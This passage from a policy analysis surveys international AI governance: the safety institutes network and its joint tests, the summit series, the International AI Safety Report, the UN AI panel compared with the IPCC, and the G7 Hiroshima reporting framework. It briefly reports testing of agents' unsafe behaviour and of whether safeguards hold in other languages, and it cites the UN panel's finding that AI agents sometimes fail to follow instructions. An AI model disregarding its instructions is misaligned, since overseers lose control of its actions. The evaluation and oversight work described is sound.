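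The network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, hosted by the United States. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but have no seats of their own, because the EU's AI Office attends for the Union. Kenya joined without having signed the statement. China is not a member, and Velasco and colleagues warned that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China might be less willing to take part in them too.

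The other lasting result of Seoul was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by sixteen developers, including Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework stating what level of severe risk it would treat as intolerable, how it would test for that level, and what it would do as a model came close. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold. The frameworks were due at the next summit, in Paris.

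About a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework by March 2025, a respectable result for a voluntary promise and partly due to the Paris deadline. Velasco and colleagues also argue that the summits strengthened safety teams inside companies and provided a basis for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But each company chose its own threshold, and the commitments gave no safety institute the task or the power to check whether a model had crossed it.

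### Three joint tests

The institutes' network has published three joint tests. The US, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot for the San Francisco meeting in November 2024 to find out whether different institutes would get the same results when testing the same model. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts when summarising a given text, and on its performance in several languages. Small differences in method changed the results a good deal, which matters if one government is to act on another's findings.

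The next exercise, in February 2025, concentrated on languages and also had a strand on cybersecurity. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the language work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The work tested whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in other languages, such as Telugu. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages besides English, from Cantonese to Kiswahili. Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of using another AI model to grade the answers.

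In July 2025 the network turned to testing AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with software tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* calls this the network's largest exercise. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks, 1,200 tools and nine languages. Two models acted as agents and two others graded them, while people who knew each language checked the grades.

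Even in the language where each did best, the two agents behaved safely in only about 57 and 35 per cent of cases. The best result in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation rather than tool use, was around 99 per cent. The comparison is loose because the models and topics differed and the set of tasks was small, but so wide a gap is hard to explain by noise alone. The grading models disagreed with human reviewers on 23 and 28 per cent of cases and were too lenient in most languages, so a government that relied on them would have overestimated the agents' safety.

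The United Kingdom led the cybersecurity strand. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of hacking challenges, making ten attempts at each task. They then changed one setting at a time. Raising the limit on each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, produced almost no extra successes. The UK AI Security Institute cautioned that stronger models might make better use of a higher limit. A year later it warned that tests with low token limits could understate cyber risks, which suggests that stronger models do benefit. Faults in the test environment also affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed, and may have caused some of those failures.

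These exercises are useful science, but they were never meant to raise an alarm. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the full report on the agent tests, explains that agent testing is so new that the results are not the main interest. The summary does not name the models, so no minister could have used it to act against a particular product. The network also has no agreed way to send an urgent finding to its members' leaders.

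American involvement also shrank. Adan and colleagues examined each institute's role in all three exercises and found that the United States did not take part in the third. They found no later published exercise by the network.

### The network under British coordination

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, which the UK government confirmed on 9 December in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025) treated the name change as part of a trend in their trade-press article, *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. The UK announcement was mostly about trust and adoption, and presented testing as the way to achieve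 both.

The members have since published only guidance, and may have stopped running joint tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points on which members agreed. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat it. They had not agreed on how much to share when a result might help an attacker, or on whether every test should be based on an explanation of how a capability could lead to real harm.

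The network published fuller guidance in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), issued under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, is a manual for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade. Much of it covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. A model may fail a task because the prompt was clumsy or because it refused to try, and a tester who stops there will report that the model can't do something a determined user could easily get it to do. The manual recommends adjusting the prompts, recording every change and checking a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement.

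It leaves out most of the tests that would matter for the hospital case. It does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, or the interpretation of results. NAAIMES has a decent reason to start with the easier material, since new evaluators will probably run automated tests first, and it refers readers elsewhere for the rest. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agents will be a priority in the next round.

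The same post still lists the United States as a member, and the manual openly builds on draft guidance from NIST. American technical work therefore continues to shape the network, even though the American institute missed the network's last joint test. Britain's coordinating role keeps the meetings going, but the network has no budget of its own, and no leader has asked it for an answer.

### Four hosts, four agendas

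Each host has chosen the summit's name and theme, and the differences are easy to see side by side.

| Summit | Host's theme | Main results | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration; statement on safety testing; commission for a scientific report | 28 countries and the EU signed the declaration, including the United States and China |
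| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent; company safety commitments; ministers' statement | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text; 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Action" on public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and governance | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; a foundation for public-interest AI | About 60 countries signed, including China and India; the United States and the United Kingdom refused |
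| New Delhi, February 2026 | People, Planet and Progress | New Delhi Declaration; company promises on usage data and multilingual testing | More than 80 countries signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China |

Britain used its control over invitations as well as the theme. It invited 28 participants to the ministers' day at Bletchley, and all of them signed the declaration. It invited a smaller group, which did not include China, to the leaders' session the next day. That group agreed with leading companies that governments should help test the next generation of models, and it backed the scientific report that became the International AI Safety Report. Sunak got both China's signature and the testing agreement by inviting different groups to the two sessions.

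France took a much broader approach, expecting more than 90 countries and running parallel tracks of which safety was only a part. There was a reasonable case for this, since most governments have no frontier developer to restrain but all have workers and schools that AI could affect. To many of them, a summit confined to the gravest risks of the most advanced models looks like a conversation among rich countries. Velasco and colleagues accept that a narrow agenda can seem to dwell on the negatives, but they worried that a wide one would draw the series into older arguments, such as those over social media.

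Common risk thresholds are the one good example in the record of a question that dropped off the agenda. At Seoul, ministers agreed to work on these thresholds, the points at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without proper safeguards, and to develop proposals before the Paris summit. The Paris statement praised the work of Bletchley and Seoul and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but it set no thresholds and assigned nobody to continue work on them. Because the Seoul text had raised the question explicitly, this omission is reasonable evidence of agenda-setting power.

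France chose the tracks for the Paris summit in 2024, before the US election, and had already moved safety testing away from the centre of the agenda when Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the summit. Trump's return made it harder to move testing back. Common thresholds would have had little chance with an administration hostile to AI regulation, whichever country was host.

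Britain and the United States, the two governments with the best-known testing institutes, both refused to sign the Paris statement, for reasons that had little in common. Britain refused at least partly because it thought the statement too weak. It complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

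India's theme was better received abroad. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider welcomed its emphasis on spreading the benefits of AI to everyone. The United States and Britain signed the declaration, probably because its initiatives were voluntary, but Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI outright at the same summit. The companies' promise to improve testing in more languages at least addressed a problem the institutes had been studying for a year. The institutes had also planned to meet in New Delhi.

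### Who went to Paris for the United States

Days before the Paris summit, Reuters reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that the American delegation would not include technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute. Vance led the delegation, and the White House science office sent officials. The report is credible, but the US government does not seem to have confirmed it or published a full delegation list.

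Other events fit this explanation. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in the week before the summit. The new administration may also not have decided what it wanted from a body it had inherited. Either way, if Reuters was right, the government that had chaired the institutes' first meeting in November bypassed its own institute in February, without closing it or overruling a finding, by sending none of its staff to the leaders' summit.

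### What changed with the names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Its original remit had included wider harms to society, so the mandate narrowed.

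The institute does not appear to be in retreat, judging by its staff and funding. It had about 30 technical staff in May 2024 and now reports more than 100. Its £66 million a year is less than the £100 million announced for the taskforce, but that was an initial sum for a new programme, not an annual budget.

If anything, the institute's publications became more informative. In May 2024 it reported on five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers could not tell whose they were, but by 2026 it was naming the developer and the model. It also kept working on topics that the word "security" might have seemed to exclude. In July 2025, for example, it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. The new name changed what ministers said the institute was for, but had much less effect on its testing.

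The American change, in June 2025, went further. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), he complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with companies and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also gained two jobs, assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American companies against what the administration considered burdensome regulation by other governments. The second job will make it harder for CAISI to persuade foreign governments that its test results are neutral.

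CAISI's published work shows the administration's influence over what it studied. Before the change, the institute's best-known evaluations were of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, asked CAISI to examine Chinese models, including for signs of Communist Party propaganda. In September CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it found were behind leading American models on performance and security. The administration had chosen the subject and the conclusion suited it, though the study may well be right, and Chinese models needed testing.

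There is little public information on whether CAISI has more or fewer staff than its predecessor. The industry consortium set up alongside the old institute grew from about 200 members to about 280, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST never published records of its meetings or achievements. In May 2026, NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name too. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*, the consortium now works on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI, though one of its six task groups still deals with chemical and biological security.

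### Proposals to repair the series

Velasco and colleagues wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* just before Paris, when the first two summits looked like a success worth protecting. Henry de Zoete, one of the main authors, had been Sunak's AI adviser and led the work on Bletchley, so the paper's praise of the early summits is partly a review of his own work. Velasco and colleagues are still candid about the weaknesses. The early hosts knew a lot about advanced AI but later ones might not, and nothing obliged a new host to finish what the last one had started.

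Their central proposal is to split each summit into separate tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI and bring together a core group of leading countries, with the main developers as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries, and the host could choose its topics, such as jobs, science or public services. Political declarations would come mainly from Track 1, so a host keen on other subjects could not push testing out of the text.

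The obvious objection is that a small group would decide for everyone else. The paper suggests criteria for membership, such as AI capability and legal authority over leading developers, but acknowledges that governments would struggle to agree on fair ones. Its provisional list has 15 countries, including China, and the European Union. China's membership might make agreement on testing harder, but it would bring in a government with authority over several important developers. The list leaves out Kenya, which belongs to the institutes' network. Critics could also say that the line between advanced AI and the rest of the field is artificial, and that line will move as cheaper models catch up.

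A steering committee drawn from Track 1 would then set that track's priorities, so that each host would not start afresh. The authors expect the members to find consensus difficult, and they worry that one interest group could capture the committee. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative launched by France and Canada, used a similar committee. The authors warn that such committees do little good if their outside experts are there for show.

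The committee would keep a multi-year roadmap, agreed with three successive hosts. This arrangement is modelled on the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet and three successive presidencies share an 18-month programme. A large country could dominate its two partners. A fixed programme might also slow a host's reaction to a new kind of AI model, so the proposal calls for regular revisions. The G20's experience points to a more basic problem, which is that a shared roadmap is of little use if one host will not speak to another.

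Interim technical meetings seem the most promising idea for the institutes. Once a year, between summits, the core group would review technical progress, discuss an update on the science and prepare material for the leaders. Experts would then have a set date for presenting their findings, rather than relying on sherpas to find them online. The meetings would also require more travel and preparation, which is hardest on small governments, and could create a two-tier system in which the real discussion happens before most countries arrive. The institutes' network already meets between summits, in San Diego and Seoul for example, but no leaders' forum has to receive what it produces.

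One proposal is to support this work with a small team that stays on from one summit to the next. A full secretariat would provide more continuity, but it would need money and a host that everyone trusted. The OECD would be an awkward host, for instance, because China is not a member.

None of these arrangements would have forced Britain and the United States to sign in Paris. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that sustained political will matters more than any particular design. A separate track for advanced AI might have met the British complaint by giving security its own text, but it would not have persuaded an American government that did not want to have the discussion.

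### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland began preparing with India well before the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). Swiss president Guy Parmelin confirmed the offer to host in New Delhi in February 2026, and Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028. Governments have informally adopted one part of the reform proposals by naming hosts about two years ahead and letting them plan together. But they did not follow the proposal by Velasco and colleagues that only Track 1 countries be eligible to host, as Switzerland is not on the provisional Track 1 list.

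The Geneva AI Summit will take place at the Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, AI as a source of prosperity for all and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the particle physics laboratory CERN, is the Swiss government's delegate for the summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and says that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results.

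The Swiss minister Albert Rosti has said he wants stable and effective processes for international discussion of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Many of the people consulted for ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) had asked for something close to this, and the report found clear frustration with summits that produce principles but don't carry them out.

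The Swiss announcements of August 2026 did not specify what text governments would negotiate, whether advanced AI would have its own track, or what the institutes' network would be asked to contribute. Gianotti knows how to run a scientific body that answers to many governments, which may help. The schedule will not help, because sixteen months will separate the New Delhi and Geneva summits, compared with six between Bletchley and Seoul.

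## Scientific reports commissioned by governments

Most governments will never test a frontier model and depend on what others publish. A minister without technical staff cannot easily tell a solid result from a company's advertising. At Bletchley Park, governments backed a scientific report that would assess the evidence for them, and the United Nations (UN) later set up a panel to do similar work. Both projects had to decide how much say governments should have over a report they had asked for, which climate scientists have argued about for decades.

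### The International AI Safety Report

As host of the Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report reviews existing research and does not test models.

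The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN. Canada, for example, nominated its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer. The advisers review a consolidated draft and may give "technical feedback only", so they can point out a wrong figure but cannot remove a sentence because their government dislikes it. Senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also comment at this stage.

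Bengio and a team of more than 30 write the reports. Under the principles that the UK government published for the first report, the chair had the final decision on scope, choice of writers and wording, and the report could record dissenting views. The writers also had full discretion over the content of the second edition, in 2026. After consulting widely, they narrowed it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

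The secretariat is the least independent part of the arrangement. For the 2026 edition, UK AISI supplied nine of the secretariat's fourteen named staff, and the other five came from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. In 2025 the UK government said it would provide the secretariat until governments agreed on a long-term international home, and it was still doing so a year later. One ministry could therefore severely disrupt the report by reassigning nine people, though there is no sign that the UK has tried to change a finding.

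The United States is not on the list of countries that nominated advisers in 2026. The first edition had named the US Commerce Department. American officials commented on drafts of the second but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed. Nobody has explained publicly whether they objected to the content or to international agreements in general.

Backing the report commits a government to very little, since Bengio and colleagues state that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government. The report lost the public support of the US government, the only one with legal authority over most of the leading developers, while China nominated an adviser. It lost little expertise, because American academics still helped to write it and American companies still reviewed it.

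### Forty experts appointed by the General Assembly

In September 2024, at a UN summit in New York, world leaders agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Diplomats then spent most of a year on the details. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries at UN negotiations on AI, describes the main dispute in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a link to the panel so they could guide its administration, and to play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that large technology companies should not influence the panel.

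The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), an outside research group, proposed a council of states alongside a committee of experts as a compromise, but the final design has no such council.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" summary report a year from the panel, along with thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. The panel's job is to synthesise existing research. The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI, so governments excluded one of the most contentious subjects before appointing any experts.

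An open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, with no more than two from any one country or employer and none from the UN's own staff. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed all of them for three years. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay also voting against. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Six months earlier, under the same president, the United States had let the founding resolution pass without asking for a vote.

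The panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Bengio therefore leads both of the main international assessments of AI. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. Because the teams overlap, a conclusion shared by both reports is weaker evidence than one reached by two unconnected teams.

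The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers many more subjects than the safety report, including farming, schools and child safety. On frontier models, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases where they do not. It also concluded that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and that the institutions needed to provide independent assessments "remain embryonic". The panel had very little time. It first met in March 2026 and released its findings on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said that the writing took about a month and a half.

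The Global Dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. According to Brookings, the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth. Under the resolution, the meeting could not make decisions, and its co-chairs had only to produce a summary. At the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, the co-chairs are supposed to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance.

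### Should the scientists recommend anything?

At the launch of the preliminary report, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. The US government had just restored access to two Anthropic models that it had forced the company to switch off.

Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he said recommendations would make the work "very politicized" and "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

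A reporter from the news agency AFP then argued that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, had spent years describing the problem and that this had not worked. Bengio answered that facts and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the facts. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. He said people who had watched it had advised the AI panel to keep the science entirely separate from the policy.

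The reporter's comparison was a little unfair, because the IPCC does not formally recommend policies either. Many of its authors campaign in their own names, and Bengio said he and Ressa also take part in policy debates outside the panel.

Bengio is right that scientists should stay silent on questions such as how much economic growth a country should give up for safety, which no experiment can answer. The case for silence is weaker once governments have stated a goal. If they want to know before release whether a model could shut down a hospital network, scientists can say which kinds of testing would probably reveal this and which would not, without telling anyone what to value. Ressa came close to doing this at the launch, when a journalist asked about urgency and she listed independent third-party assessment, national and regional safety institutes, technical secondments to regulators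 and the reporting of incidents.

A strict division of labour also requires someone other than the scientists to prescribe policy. Ressa said that this would happen at the Global Dialogue the following week, but governments had designed the Dialogue for discussion.

### Is the UN panel independent?

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown that it was independent of either companies or governments. They object that outsiders cannot check the panel's independence, but they do not claim that anyone has captured it. The five authors work at Umeå University in Sweden, and Dignum served on the UN advisory body that had recommended creating such a panel.

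Their best evidence concerns money and personal interests. The panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology industry, but it does not give the amounts or the conditions. It also did not publish declarations of its members' interests. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must continue to do so, but the resolution does not say that the public may see the disclosures. Published declarations would let readers judge members' ties to companies and governments for themselves. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the appointments because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

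Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel smoothed over its disagreements. Its mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point. Ressa's own account supports this criticism, and suggests that the text could become more cautious without a government official in the room. She told reporters that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and called the result the floor of their concern.

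Critics also object that the panel warns against safety assessments by developers but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This is a fair objection, but the panel cannot easily fix the problem because companies control access to the models. More published tests by safety institutes would help. The critics' claim that the report neglects the everyday harms of existing systems in favour of catastrophic risks is less convincing, since whole sections deal with human rights, economic effects and children.

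Tucker and colleagues ask whether governments can filter the panel's text, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. The UN's own documents partly answer this question. According to the United Nations, the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The panel states that it had full discretion over the content, and its members have promised not to take instructions from any government. Drafting staff answer to the panel on matters of substance. These safeguards do not settle the questions about donors and conflicts of interest.

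Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its members' interests, its method for reaching conclusions and records of its deliberations, and to present competing views where scientists disagree. They also ask governments and the UN for pooled funding and a firewall between the panel and its secretariat. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat but has policy aims of its own, and Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give it that job. In February, Britain had made a milder request for transparency, urging the new members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Disclosure would be easy and would address most of the criticism. Publishing full records of deliberations is harder to justify, because members from some countries might speak less freely if their governments could read what they had said.

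### Line-by-line approval in climate science

The IPCC gives governments much more control over the final text. Its member governments agree on the outline of each report and nominate experts, and an elected bureau of scientists selects the authors from these nominees. Scientists write the long chapters, and governments accept them without editing them line by line. For the short summary for policymakers, the part most officials read, delegates meet the authors for several days and go through the draft one sentence at a time until nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters, but they cannot keep a sentence over a delegate's objection.

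In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on how to cut emissions, which included a section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter behind that section, complained in an open letter to the report's co-chairs. He wrote that the delegates would approve the section only after the authors had removed everything that made any government uncomfortable, almost three quarters of the text, and he suggested calling the result a summary by policymakers. Many of the delegates also negotiated for their countries in the UN climate talks, so they were editing an assessment of their own work.

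The summary that governments approved says little more about the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries, than that it offers lessons, which the summary does not specify. The longer technical summary, which governments do not approve line by line, explains that the treaty had limited effects because some countries never ratified it, some missed their targets and it covered only part of the world economy.

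The same meeting also shows the benefit of government approval. Delegates, including those from oil-exporting countries, accepted a finding that scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C had global emissions 40 to 70 per cent lower in 2050 than in 2010. In June 2015 the G7's leaders, meeting at Schloss Elmau in Germany, backed the upper end of that range as a global goal. Their own governments had already agreed to the numbers, so the leaders could not easily dismiss them as the opinion of a few scientists. The leaders called the range an IPCC "recommendation", although it was only a finding about scenarios.

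Governments meeting in Berlin agreed to a demanding global figure but removed text that might have embarrassed particular countries. They would probably treat an AI report the same way under the same rules. Delegates might accept that frontier models can help attackers, but dispute any sentence that named a country's companies or compared national regulators.

### Political ownership and scientific independence

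Approval makes it harder for a government to deny a finding, because its own delegates agreed to it, but it also gives every government a chance to weaken the text. Independent authors can write what they think the evidence shows, but a government that dislikes the result can ignore it without consequence. Oweke describes this as a dilemma between political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and warns that scientists who are completely isolated from governments may produce findings that no policymaker uses.

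The United States decided not to back the 2026 safety report, but the writers did not need its consent, so they did not have to cut anything. Under line-by-line approval, they would have had to bargain to keep the United States in, and might have lost passages on the risks of models made by American companies. Even then, the United States might have left. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it was also leaving the IPCC, although American delegates had approved the panel's summaries for decades.

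The IPCC's slow pace is another argument against copying it. Its assessment cycles last six to seven years, although much of that time goes into writing and review rather than approval. The UN panel must report every year and can publish briefs in between. Bengio's team issued two updates between its first and second editions because the technology had changed so much. Even these schedules are too slow for an urgent warning like the hospital finding. These reports can help a government prepare for such a warning, but they cannot replace a safety institute that tests the model.

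Governments can also have some ownership of a report without controlling its wording if they comment on drafts publicly. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts with the authors' replies, so anyone can see what a government tried to change and whether it succeeded. The AI bodies could do the same without requiring governments to approve the text. A promise from governments to respond to the findings would be harder to get but would probably do more good.

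### What leaders have done with the AI reports

No leaders' forum appears to have taken a decision because of either AI report. The closest candidate came in May 2024, when ministers in Seoul agreed to develop common risk thresholds, days after the interim safety report came out. The timing is consistent with the report having influenced them, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own thresholds, so the idea was already public.

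The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and the UK government said that the report's insights would "inform crucial discussions" there. But the leaders' statement left out risk thresholds. Yoshua Bengio's team published the second edition shortly before the New Delhi summit, whose declaration relied on voluntary initiatives.

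One explanation is that the climate reports fed into treaty negotiations. After the IPCC's first assessment in 1990, governments began negotiating a climate treaty, which leaders signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Later assessments fed into talks under that treaty, where delegates had to reach some agreement. The AI reports go instead to summits whose hosts have already chosen the theme, or to a Dialogue that has no power to make decisions.

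The UN panel may not have long to change this. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and governments cannot edit its findings. However, they will review the agreement behind the panel during the General Assembly session that opens that September, and may then decide whether the panel continues.

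## The G7, the OECD and the AI company chiefs at Évian

Much of the evidence in the scientific reports comes from AI companies. Since 2023 the G7 has tried to get these companies to explain, in a common format, how they find and manage the risks of their systems. Leaders started this effort, ministers and officials developed it, and the OECD now runs it. The leaders who met at Évian in June 2026 did not mention it in their texts. On the last day of the summit they had lunch with about a dozen technology executives, three of whom had their own proposals for international cooperation on AI.

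### From Hiroshima to a questionnaire

The G7's leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. Their digital ministers adopted a policy framework that December, and the leaders then endorsed it. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy framework's two main texts, both of which are voluntary. The guiding principles are for everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code of conduct is for developers and sets out 11 actions, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting on them publicly, marking AI-generated content and helping to develop technical standards.

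In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 committed to developing a way to monitor whether companies follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. A working group of G7 officials then asked the OECD to design it, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched the finished version on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

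Both steps were orchestration in Abbott and colleagues' terms, because the G7 could only ask the OECD for help and the OECD could only invite companies to report. The work continued through three changes of G7 presidency and outlasted the Seoul ministers' plan for common risk thresholds. But it was slow, and the OECD did not publish the first reports until spring 2025, almost two years after the Hiroshima summit.

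### What companies report and who checks it

Each company in the first round answered 39 questions in seven sections. The questions covered how the company identifies and tests for risks, how it protects its systems, what it tells users about the systems' limits, who in the company is responsible when something goes wrong, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and what it does to spread the benefits of AI. The OECD wanted companies to explain their methods, not just answer yes or no.

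The answers to the questionnaire mostly describe the company rather than a particular model. A developer whose newest model had shut down a hospital network in a test could truthfully report that it tests for hacking ability, has a procedure for incidents and works with outside evaluators, without disclosing that result. Companies are also supposed to report only once a year, which is too infrequent for the questionnaire to work as a warning system.

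According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. It may request supporting information that is not public, but it does not assess the substance of the answers. The organisation attests that they are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD warns on the page where it publishes the reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them beforehand. Organisations that report can appear under a "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process, but the OECD says the brand is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

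The OECD can remove an organisation from the brand's listing if it gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. Because no staff check the substance of the reports, a journalist, a whistleblower or a safety institute that had tested the model would probably have to notice the problem first. The Basel Committee, by comparison, reviewed every member's capital rules against the agreed standard. However, the OECD has no right to inspect developers, and claiming to have verified their reports would be worse than an honest disclaimer.

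### What studies of the reports found

In its own analysis of the first 20 reports, the OECD (2025) found that many developers were using increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts.

Bogen and colleagues went further, reading all 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveying 110 people, and interviewing developers, civil society groups and some of the framework's designers. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), and the rest took a mixed or different approach.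 Several marked questions as not applicable. Anyone trying to find out which developer tests most thoroughly for cyber risks would have to compare reports that differ in scope and perspective.

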